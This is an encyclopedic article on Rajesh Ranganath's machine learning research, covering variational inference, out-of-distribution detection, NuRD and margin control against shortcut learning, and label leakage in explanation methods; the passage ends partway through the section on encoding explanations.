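# Rajesh Ranganath on shortcut learning, spurious correlations and preference learning

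## Ranganath's career and early work, to 2021

Rajesh Ranganath is a machine learning researcher at New York University (NYU). He works on probabilistic models and their use in medicine, and much of his research concerns models that score well on the data their builders gathered but have learned something other than what the builders wanted. He has studied this failure, nearly always with co-authors, in image classifiers, clinical prediction, methods for explaining a model's output and, since 2024, language models that learn from human preferences.

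Ranganath studied computer science as an undergraduate at Stanford. The earliest papers listed on his page date from 2009. One, with Dan Jurafsky and Dan McFarland, is about detecting flirtation in speed dates. Another, with Honglak Lee, Roger Grosse and Andrew Ng, describes an early neural network for images and won the best application paper prize at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). He then did his doctorate at Princeton with David Blei, a specialist in probabilistic models. His early work in medicine includes a 2015 model, published with Blei and others, that predicts the progression of chronic kidney disease from health records. He has been a research affiliate at MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science.

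At NYU, Ranganath's group, the Rajesh Lab, works across the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, the Center for Data Science and the medical centre, Langone Health. He is now Associate Professor of Computer Science and Data Science, according to the Center's page *Rajesh Ranganath*, which also records a CAREER Award from the National Science Foundation in 2022. His own page still lists him as Assistant Professor, but its newest paper is from 2022.

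### Black box variational inference

Ranganath's most prominent early paper is about computing the posterior, a problem that probabilistic modellers cannot avoid. A probabilistic model explains observed data x (say, a patient's lab results) by unobserved variables z (the course of the disease). The posterior is the distribution of z given x, and for most interesting models nobody can compute it exactly. In variational inference, the modeller chooses a family of simpler distributions q, with adjustable parameters λ, and searches for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

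For most models the search used to need its own round of algebra. Ranganath, Gerrish and Blei (2014), in *Black Box Variational Inference*, did away with most of that. They wrote the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction in which to adjust λ, as an average over q itself:

$$\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\nabla_\lambda \log q(z \mid \lambda)\,\big(\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid \lambda)\big)\big]$$

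The method estimates the average by drawing values of z from q, evaluating the expression for each, and taking the mean. It then adjusts λ slightly and repeats. The user supplies only a function for log p(x, z). The estimate is right on average, but without correction it is so noisy that the steps would have to be very small, so the authors reduced the noise in two ways. For each parameter, they dropped the terms of the model that don't affect it, and they subtracted a quantity that averages zero but rises and falls with the noise. In their tests, the method reached better predictions much faster than a comparable sampling method, and they used it to try out several models of patient records.

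The paper won AISTATS's *Test of Time Award* ten years later, in 2024. The noise persists, though. In *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference*, Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues (2024) describe the method as widely used, but say its optimization is unreliable and needs manual tuning by experts.

### Prediction when the data change

One example can illustrate most of the terms used in Ranganath's later work. A classifier has to tell cows from penguins in photographs. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand on grass and most of the penguins on snow.

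The training distribution is the process that produces those photographs, and the test distribution is the process that produces the photographs the classifier is later used on. Textbook theory assumes the two are the same. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, that this assumption often fails in real applications and that performance then drops considerably. Data from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

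Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to make its average loss over the training examples as small as possible. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It never reaches zero, so a model can keep lowering its loss by growing more confident about photographs it already classifies correctly.

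This procedure does not require the classifier to use the animal. Suppose 95% of the training photographs have the usual background, grass for cows and snow for penguins. A classifier that uses only the background is then right 95% of the time. In a place where 95% of cows stand on snow and 95% of penguins stand on grass, it is right 5% of the time. The background is a nuisance, a variable whose relationship with the label changes between settings. The link between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. When the model uses the background instead of the animal, the background is a shortcut. The animal's shape is a stable feature because its relationship with the label stays the same on any background.

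One approach is to make the classifier use the animal, as much of Ranganath's work from 2021 on tries to do. Another is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which leaves the classifier alone and screens out inputs too unlike the training data. In 2021 he published a paper with Lily Zhang and Mark Goldstein on why a natural way of doing this goes wrong.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new examples. Some kinds also give any image a likelihood, meaning its probability or density under the model. In 2019, Nalisnick's and Hendrycks's groups reported that the obvious detector, which flags images with low likelihood, can fail. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, gives higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to clothing.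 A model trained on CIFAR-10, which has animals and vehicles, does the same for the house numbers of SVHN.

This detector is usually judged by its AUC, the chance that a random in-distribution image has a higher likelihood than a random out-of-distribution one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) trained a model called PixelCNN++ on images of clothing and tested it against images of digits. The AUC was 0.097, meaning the digit had the higher likelihood in about nine pairs out of ten.

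Their first result is about detectors in general. A detector turns each input x into a score φ(x) and accepts or rejects on the score alone. Grant it perfect knowledge of the training distribution P. Provided that different inputs can share a score, one can build a foreign distribution Q that defeats it:

1. Keep the distribution of scores exactly as it is under P.
2. Among inputs with the same score, shift some probability from one group of inputs to the others.

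Q now differs from P, but the detector's scores have the same distribution under both. Whatever the rejection rule, the detector rejects inputs from Q exactly as often as inputs from P, and its AUC is 0.5. The paper's example uses a round two-dimensional bell curve as P and a detector based on its density. Moving every sample onto the diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre, leaves its score unchanged because density under P depends only on that distance.

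The proof means that nobody can call a detector good, or better than another, without stating which foreign data it is for. Every such detector fails on some foreign data, but the proof does not produce a single foreign dataset on which all detectors fail. It also does not explain the result on the digits, since 0.097 is far below chance.

#### The typical set

Before 2021, a popular explanation of the puzzle was that the models might be fine. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is 3²⁵ (roughly 850 billion) times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. Yet all heads will almost never occur, because the mixed sequences are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. Information theorists call these ordinary sequences the typical set. On this view, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can likewise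 give an image of a house number a high probability and still almost never generate one.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input lies in the model's typical set rather than whether its likelihood is high. Their test succeeded in many of the hard cases, though results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) built another test on the same idea and took its success as a sign that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is not faulty.

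Zhang and colleagues raise three objections. One is that if house numbers can have high likelihood under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, then the two distributions overlap, so no detector can separate them perfectly. This is correct, but the proof only shows that the error is above zero, and it could be far too small to notice.

The next objection is that when P and Q overlap, a wrong model of P can outperform the right one. The best possible score for telling P from Q is the ratio of their probabilities, so a model of P that is skewed towards this ratio outperforms P itself. To show this, Ranganath and his co-authors treated an existing image model, Glow, as the true distribution, then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples and stopped early. Against photographs of celebrity faces, the true model had an AUC of 0.96 and the smaller one 0.98. The gap is small and comes from one pair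 of datasets, but it shows that a wrong model can score higher than the true one.

The last objection seems to me the best of the three, so far as the choice of the typical set goes.

If the sequence of all heads replaces one ordinary mixed sequence in the typical set, the new set is the same size and has slightly more probability. But a detector using the new set would treat all heads as normal and the ordinary sequence as anomalous. The typical set is therefore not unique in being small and holding nearly all the probability. It differs from such sets in that its members are about equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason to base detection on that property.

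#### Estimation error

Their own explanation is that the models are wrong about these images. One would not expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples one took, so its true probability there should be zero, but the models assign it some probability.

A model can give foreign images higher probability than genuine ones and still rarely generate them, which could explain why these models never seem to generate house numbers. In the paper's example, P is uniform over a million images, so each has probability 10⁻⁶, and there are 10,000 foreign images outside P. A model takes 1% of the probability away from the genuine images and spreads it evenly over the foreign ones. Each foreign image then has probability 10⁻⁶, while each genuine one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every foreign image is more probable than any genuine one. Yet 99 of every 100 images that the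 model generates are genuine, and its average log-likelihood on genuine images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With only 100 foreign images, each still at probability 10⁻⁶, the average log-likelihood is −13.8156 and one generated image in 10,000 is foreign. The usual checks on a generative model would hardly detect an error of that size.

The example works only if the foreign set is much smaller than the genuine one. That is plausible for smooth pictures such as digits, since there are far more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a plain surface, but nobody has counted them.

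Zhang and colleagues suspect that the error comes from the combination of network design and training objective. Maximum likelihood training penalises a model severely for giving too little probability to a real image, so it favours models that spread probability too widely. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, had found that one family of generative models learns local correlations between pixels, which fits this suspicion. Zhang and colleagues also retrained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of digits while keeping that of clothing high. This raised the AUC from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood on clothing fell only from −1550 to −1562. So the network can represent a good solution that ordinary training does not find. The retraining does not provide a practical detector, because it used the digits that the model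 then had to detect.

Both explanations predict that typicality tests work, so the tests' success does not favor either one. If a model assigns too high a likelihood to out-of-distribution images, their likelihoods lie unusually far above the training average, and a test that measures distance from that average will detect them.

#### The entropy reply

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer what is probably the strongest rival account. They split the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to a dataset Q into two parts:

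$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) - H(Q)$$

The first part measures how badly the model fits Q. The second, the entropy H(Q), measures how varied Q is and does not depend on the model. A dataset with little variety can therefore get a high likelihood even when the model fits it badly.

In the million-image example, the divergence is 4.61 and the entropy 9.21 for the foreign images, against 0.01 and 13.82 for the genuine ones. The model fits the foreign set several hundred times worse but still gives it a higher average log-likelihood, because its images vary so little. A perfect model would give the foreign images probability zero, making the divergence infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset that. We can therefore use entropy to predict which foreign datasets a flawed model will fail to detect, but it explains a perfect model's failure only if the two distributions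 overlap. The dispute is over whether CIFAR-10 "contains" house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption about this is untestable.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) addresses the more general question of when detection is possible at all, and cites the 2021 paper. Ranganath's group has also applied OOD detection to particle physics. The Rajesh Lab lists among its work a 2024 paper on particle decays at the Large Hadron Collider, in which he and his co-authors learned features from several kinds of background and used them to pick out anomalies, rather than fitting a generative model to the most common background process.

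### Workshops and a tutorial

By 2022 many researchers were studying spurious correlations. That July, ICML hosted a workshop called *Spurious correlations, Invariance, and Stability (SCIS)*. On its web page, the organizers counted more than 50 closely related papers at three recent conferences. They also listed open questions: how to define a spurious correlation precisely, how to evaluate models when there is one, and when to expect a given method to work or fail. They wanted to bring together researchers in causality, algorithmic fairness and reliability testing, who had been working on much the same problem with little contact.

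Ranganath was not among the nine organizers, but two people close to him were, Goldstein and Aahlad Puli. According to Puli's CV, he was Ranganath's doctoral student from 2018 to 2024 and led the work on NuRD, a training method that breaks the link between nuisance and label. Goldstein and Puli also helped organize the second workshop in 2023, where Ranganath co-wrote a poster on shortcut learning, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance and Stability*. That year's panel was on scale and safety, and ICML's *Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance, and Stability* (2023) lists Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Samuel Bowman of NYU and Anthropic among the speakers. According to the same page, there was "little consensus" on best practices, formal frameworks or evaluation.

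NeurIPS (2024) lists Yoav Wald, Puli and Maggie Makar as the presenters of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, again without Ranganath. According to the abstract, the tutorial would cover a single formal framework for existing research, a review of benchmarks and, at the end, large models. One of its examples is image models that classified the chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients by shoulder height, which reflected how hospitals happened to take the scans early in the pandemic. Another is language models that are misled by syntax when they judge whether one sentence follows from another, a weakness that persists in larger models.

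## Why models rely on shortcuts, and two ways to prevent it, 2021 to 2024

In a blurred photograph, grass is useful evidence that the animal is a cow, so a classifier that uses the background is right more often in training than one that uses only the animal. In a sharp photograph, the animal alone is enough to determine the label, yet classifiers often use the background anyway. Ranganath and his co-authors have proposed a remedy for each situation. NuRD (2021) makes the background useless for prediction, but someone has to identify the background as the nuisance. Margin control (2023) changes the loss function and does not require this, but its theory covers only the case of sharp photographs.

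### NuRD

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, consider a family of distributions that all have the form

$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid y, z)$$

Here y is the label (cow or penguin), z is the nuisance (grass or snow) and x is the photograph. Only the middle factor differs between members of the family. For example, 90% of cows might stand on grass in one country and 10% in another, while cows are equally common in both countries and a cow on grass looks the same. The training data come from one member, and the model has to work on all the others.

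NuRD's first step gives each training example the weight p(y)/p(y | z), where y is the label and z is the feature the model should not rely on, such as the background. Take 50 photographs of cows and 50 of penguins, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the penguins on snow. There are 45 cows on grass and 5 on snow. Since 90% of the animals on grass are cows, each cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Only 10% of the animals on snow are cows, so each cow on snow gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both groups of cows now have a total weight of 25. The same happens with the penguins, so all four groups count equally and the background no longer predicts the animal. The weighting adds noise, because just five photographs of cows on snow now make up a quarter of the weighted training set.

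When the nuisance is a feature such as the whole border of an image, counting groups is impossible, so NuRD trains a network to predict the label from the border and uses the predicted probabilities in the weights. A network that had memorized its training data would give every correct label a probability of 1, and the weights would have no effect. To avoid this, NuRD splits the data into parts and computes the weights for each part with a network trained on the rest.

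Reweighting is enough if every feature depends on either the animal or the background. It can fail when a feature mixes them. In one of the paper's examples, the label y is 0 or 1, the nuisance z is a number, and the model sees two features:

- x₁ = y − z, plus a lot of noise
- x₂ = y + z, plus almost none

In training, z tends to be higher when y is 1. Reweighting removes that link, but x₂ still predicts y, with z now acting as noise, so the model learns to use x₂. In the test data, z tends to be lower when y is 1, and x₂ averages 0.1 when y is 1 and 0.9 when it is not. A model trained on perfectly reweighted data is about 47% accurate there, slightly worse than chance. Predicting from the sum x₁ + x₂ gives 62% accuracy whatever the link between z and y, because z cancels.

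The second step, distillation, finds such combinations without knowing the formula. Anyone who has x₂ would like to know z as well, since subtracting it gives y. Anyone who has the sum gains nothing from z. So NuRD looks for a representation r(x) that predicts the label well but leaves nothing for the nuisance to add:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid r(x))\big] - \lambda\, I\big([y, r(x)];\, z\big)$$

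The average is over the reweighted data. I is mutual information, which is zero only when the nuisance z is independent of the label and the representation jointly. A second network estimates I by learning to distinguish real examples from examples with shuffled nuisances. The model needs the nuisance only during training.

Ranganath and his coauthors prove that a representation of this kind never predicts worse, on any member of the family, than ignoring the photograph and guessing from how common each label is. They also prove that if one such representation captures everything the others know about the label, it predicts best among them on every member. The comparison excludes models that use the nuisance, which do better wherever the old link persists. On the two-feature example, standard training (ERM) scored 84% on data like the training data and NuRD scored 71%. With the link reversed,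 ERM scored 39% and NuRD 58%.

### Three tests with the link reversed

The other tests used images. In each, the nuisance matched the label 90% of the time in the training data and 10% of the time in the test data.

| Test | Nuisance given to NuRD | ERM, training link | ERM, reversed | NuRD, training link | NuRD, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Most intense pixel | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
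| Waterbirds | Image border | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | Image border | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten zeros and ones in red or green. The digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time, so colour predicted the label better in training, and a model that ignores colour can score at most 75%. NuRD reached that maximum. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is water or land. A model trained on data with no link between bird and background scored 90%. Measured against that score, NuRD recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

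For the X-rays, the authors took most pneumonia cases from one hospital dataset, MIMIC, and most healthy cases from another, CheXpert. A scanner leaves traces across the whole image, so cropping can't remove them. The border contains these traces but no lung, which makes it a convenient stand-in for the hospital. NuRD's 61% is far better than 37%, but the authors say it is too low for clinical use. The test is also about as favourable to NuRD as it could be, because the link between hospital and diagnosis is completely reversed, so any use of the nuisance lowers accuracy. ERM would have looked much better if the link had only weakened.

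Another version of NuRD generates new images in which the nuisances are independent of the label, instead of reweighting existing ones. It did worse, with 68% on Colored-MNIST and 41% on the X-rays, and on Waterbirds its classifiers were no better than chance.

### Naming the nuisance

NuRD requires someone to know what the nuisance is. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that some such knowledge is unavoidable. For any learning algorithm, there is a family in which one predictor is 90% accurate on every member, yet the algorithm, given only inputs and labels from one member, does no better than chance on another. The proof builds two families that share a member, but no single model can do well on both. Given data from the shared member, the algorithm has to return the same model whichever family the data came from. Roughly, the same photographs could come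 from a world where shape is stable and backgrounds vary, or the reverse.

Ranganath and his co-authors address the objection by using knowledge of what the stable feature looks like, which people often have even when they can't list the nuisances. They destroy the stable feature and train a network to predict the label from what is left. If the network predicts better than chance, it must be using nuisances, and its probabilities can replace p(y | z) in NuRD's weights. To destroy an animal's shape, for example, they cut the image into small squares and shuffle them, or blank out the centre.

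On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.0%, while NuRD scored 87.2% with the true background labels and 86.9% with shuffled squares instead. On X-rays of enlarged hearts, ERM scored 65.3%, and NuRD scored 81.7% with known nuisances, 77.0% with shuffled squares and 78.7% with the centre blanked out. Pneumonia was left out because even known nuisances did not give good results. The corruptions thus gave most of the benefit without anyone having to name the nuisance. However, adding random noise to the Waterbirds images gave 82.0%, so a good part of the gain there didn't depend on a carefully chosen corruption.

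The method can fail in two ways. Shuffling the squares may leave a small stable feature, such as a beak, intact, and the final model then learns to ignore beaks. Shuffling may also destroy a nuisance. If dogs often appear beside cows, it can break up the dog along with the cow, and the final model can then still use dogs to identify cows.

Sometimes the nuisance is known but not recorded for everyone, as is common in health data. Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, show that imposing independence only on the complete records can reject a good model or pass a bad one, because independence among those records doesn't imply independence among all of them. They correct for this by modelling which records are complete, predicting the missing values, or doing both. Doing both works if either model is right. These corrections assume that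 whether a value is missing depends only on the input and the label.

On handwritten digits with textured backgrounds, ERM scored 13%, using only complete records scored 63%, and the combined correction scored 72%, close to the 74% possible with nothing missing. There was little to gain on real hospital data, where the task was to predict long stays in intensive care. ERM scored 64%, and predicting the missing values scored 66%, the same as with complete data. The combined correction, the most sophisticated estimator, scored only 62% because it was too noisy. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) deals with missing labels instead of missing nuisances, and makes the stronger assumption that they are missing completely at random.

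NuRD also helps with OOD detection. Many detectors flag an input when a classifier is unsure about it. A classifier that relies on water will label a boat a water bird with high confidence, so the detector doesn't flag the boat. In 2023, Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained the classifier on reweighted data and raised the AUC on Waterbirds from 82.1 to 86.9 out of 100. They left out the distillation penalty for this kind of detector. When a photograph plainly shows its background, a background label adds no information, so reweighting alone meets NuRD's condition. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from 2025, addresses spurious correlations without requiring anyone to name the nuisance, by adjusting a trained model's summary of each class.

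### Shortcuts that add nothing

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a model could bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero without using the background. That model would work on any background. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why training doesn't produce it.

They study an artificial task in which each example is a list of 300 numbers and the label y is 1 or −1. The first number is a shortcut, 10z, where z equals y in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The second number is y itself. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. A model that put all its positive weight on the second number would classify every example correctly. But after 50,000 passes through 1,000 training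 examples, the model was 100% accurate on the training data and less than 40% accurate on the test data. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the rest.

The proposed explanation concerns margins. In this task, the margin is the total multiplied by y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the weights. Earlier work had proved that, on data a linear model can classify perfectly, their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution. This solution is the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every example a margin of at least 1.

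Keeping the weights small favours the shortcut over the stable feature. Suppose the shortcut disagrees with the label in only 5 of the 1,000 examples, and the size of the weights is measured by the sum of their squares. Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. The shortcut's values are so large that a weight of 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the sum, gives 995 examples a margin of 3. The other five have a margin of −3 and need another 4 to reach 1. Each example has almost 300 noise values, and tiny weights spread across them can supply the 4 while hardly changing the other examples' margins. These weights add about 0.27, which brings the sum to 0.36, about a third of the sum for the stable feature.

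The paper proves more generally that if the exceptions are few compared with the number of dimensions, and the shortcut is large enough, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. The model then does worse than chance on new exceptions, because the noise it memorized doesn't help with them. Unlike many earlier explanations of shortcuts, this one doesn't require a model with more weights than examples.

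I doubt it explains the experiment, though. With 90% agreement there are about 100 exceptions, and fitting those through noise would require at least 1.3, more than using the stable feature requires. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed some constant times about 800, and the experiment has 300. So the max-margin solution there probably relies on the stable feature, and training had not come close to it. A more likely cause is that the model learns the shortcut faster. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so its weight grows first, and once every training example is right there is little gradient left to undo it.

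### Margin control

The remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. If every training example must have the same margin, rather than just a margin above 1, using the shortcut makes this harder to achieve, because it raises the margin of most examples and lowers that of the exceptions. Ranganath and his coauthors prove that, with 1,000 examples and 300 weights, every solution that meets this requirement puts all its weight on the stable feature.

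They test four loss functions that push margins towards a common value. The simplest adds a penalty on the square of the margin m:

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2$$

With λ = 0.1, the loss falls until the margin is about 1.2 and then rises, so the model isn't rewarded for growing more confident about easy examples beyond that point. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this penalty in 2021 for a different reason.

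The benchmarks were Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. Just Train Twice (JTT), a rival method, trains one model normally, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

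| Labels used for tuning | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and shortcut | ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| | JTT | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% |
| | Squared penalty | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Class only | ERM | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| | JTT | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| | Squared penalty | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

The lower half is more interesting because the methods there use no information about the shortcut, even to choose settings. All four losses beat ERM and JTT on all three datasets, and they take no longer to train than ERM.

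The comparison with JTT is less reliable than it looks. Each figure averages only two runs. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, largely the same group ran JTT on Waterbirds with its original authors' settings and got 86.5%, not 71.7%. That would beat every margin-control loss in the paper the table comes from. ERM is also sensitive to settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay changed its score by more than 20 points. The authors suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, which would make them an unintended form of margin control.

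The theory is also incomplete for large networks. When a model has more weights than examples, many solutions give equal margins, and some can use the shortcut. The benchmark results suggest that training still tends to produce a good solution, but no one has proved this.

Extra knowledge is always necessary, and margin control gets it by assuming that some feature determines the label, so it can work without naming a nuisance. Under that assumption, a single cow on snow is enough to rule out the background. The assumption is false in Colored-MNIST, where colour predicts the label 90% of the time and the digit only 75%, and equal margins would give no reason to choose the digit. NuRD can handle that case.

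Under the max-margin account, reweighting the examples, as NuRD does, doesn't change the smallest model weights that fit the data. A linear model that can fit its data perfectly therefore reaches the same solution with or without reweighting if it trains long enough. NuRD's success on Waterbirds may be partly due to using a model from before training converged, chosen because it did best on held-out reweighted data.

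### Language models

The group's language experiments outside preference training mostly concern whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "The cat chased the dog", but a model that counts shared words will predict that it does. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, the group fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, and tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to catch such shortcuts. Standard training scored 63.6%. A debiasing method scored 69.3% when it was given the shortcuts and 68.4% when it had to infer them from sentences with shuffled word order. The group used 1,000 HANS examples to help choose how to shuffle the words, so the 68.4% result still relied on some knowledge of the shortcuts.

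These gains are modest, and BERT is many generations older than the models of 2026, so the experiments don't show how much current models rely on shortcuts. However, the 2024 NeurIPS tutorial's example of models misled by syntax suggests that increasing size alone doesn't solve the problem. Neither method transfers easily to a model that writes text. Margin control assumes that the input determines the right answer, but most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways. NuRD needs a nuisance that someone can specify or isolate, and a long answer has many possible nuisances, as work on preference data has also found.

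### What counts as spurious

All of this assumes that we can tell a spurious correlation from a good one. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys 65 machine learning papers and concludes that researchers use the word in at least four other ways: for correlations that are irrelevant to the task, that fail on new data, that a human would not use, or that cause harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the moon, so the link between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and useful for prediction.

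Bell and Wang object that researchers who judge a correlation by whether it holds in new data, as Ranganath's group does, rarely specify which new data they mean, and no correlation holds under every possible change. This objection applies less to NuRD than to most methods, because its family of distributions defines exactly what may change and what may not. But researchers still have to choose the family, and they can't do so from the data alone.

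Goldstein and colleagues, for instance, treat body mass index as a nuisance in predicting diabetes because the two are linked in the United States but less reliably in India and Taiwan, though doctors would still consider it relevant. In their intensive care test, the nuisance is whether the hospital recorded the patient as white, partly because using race may be inappropriate even if it predicts well. Even relying on a scanner's mark on an X-ray doesn't hurt accuracy as long as the scanner and the mix of patients stay the same. Judging by the results on data like the training set, a hospital that could count on those conditions would lose 14 points of accuracy by choosing NuRD over ERM.

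## Data, explanations and clinical models that look better than they are, 2021 to 2025

Software can highlight the parts of an X-ray, or the words in a patient's notes, that mattered most to a model's prediction. A hospital that suspects its model of relying on a scanner's mark can use such software to check. But Ranganath and his co-authors have found that these explanations can get excellent scores and still mislead. They have also studied how clinical models can disappoint when developers add data from a second hospital, or when doctors start acting on the predictions.

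### Explanations that pass on the answer

Suppose an explanation method can show only one pixel of each chest X-ray. It shows a blank pixel in the left corner if the patient has pneumonia and one in the right corner if the patient is healthy. Anyone who knows this code can diagnose every patient from the pixel's position, even though the pixel explains nothing about pneumonia.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that some popular methods learn codes like this. Two of them, L2X and INVASE, train a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector receives the whole image and picks some pixels, and the predictor receives only those pixels and predicts the label. Training rewards correct predictions and keeps the selection small, through either a penalty or a fixed limit. The selector can classify the image itself and encode the answer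 in its choice of pixels, because the predictor can learn whatever code the selector uses. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty never needs more than one pixel.

On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model that used the whole image.

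The remedy is to train the predictor on randomly chosen pixels. EVAL-X, a method for scoring explanations, hides each pixel with 50% probability and trains a network to predict the label from the rest. Because the choice is random, the network can learn only from the values of the visible pixels. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's explanations fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, the group's own explanation method, trains its selector using a predictor of this kind, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

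Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the highlighted regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and L2X's was 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X finds medically relevant regions, though a model could still use something else to make its prediction.

A subtler failure is leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, suppose a model predicts which patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to show, then leave the result out of the explanation. In simulations with a feature of this kind, L2X and INVASE included it for between 24% and 62% of examples, while REAL-X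 always did.

### Label leakage

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, three of the most widely used explanation methods, have a related problem, although they don't train a selector in this way. They score each feature by how much it supports a class that someone has to choose. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give the example of a discharge summary containing the phrase "denies chest pain". The full summary might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. An explanation for the class "will return" could leave out "denies", because that word counts against that class, and the chance would then appear to be 80%.

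An explanation generated for the true label can predict that label better than the full input does, a problem called label leakage. All three clinical datasets in the study (heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries) showed signs of it. Estimation error can produce the same pattern, but it seemed too small to account for most of the difference.

Explaining the model's predicted class instead prevents leakage on average, since the explanation no longer depends on the true label, but it can still make the prediction for an individual patient look too certain. The proposed alternative, SHAP-KL, favours features that keep the predicted probabilities of all classes close to those from the full input, so it would favour keeping "denies".

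In theory, the best method by their measure is of this type, but in practice the advantage was small. On heart recordings, REAL-X scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM −0.069, where higher is better. On discharge summaries, LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618. A method of the new type won clearly only on the retinal photographs. The older methods remain useful when a researcher cares about the same class for every input, for example when asking which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria growing.

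### A definition of encoding

By 2024 there were several examples of explanations that gave away the label, but no general definition. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. Let $x_v$ be the values that the explanation shows, and let $E_v = 1$ mean that the method chose to show those features. An explanation is encoding if, for more than a negligible share of inputs, the choice adds information about the label y:

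$$p(y \mid x_v,\, E_v = 1) \neq p(y \mid x_v)$$

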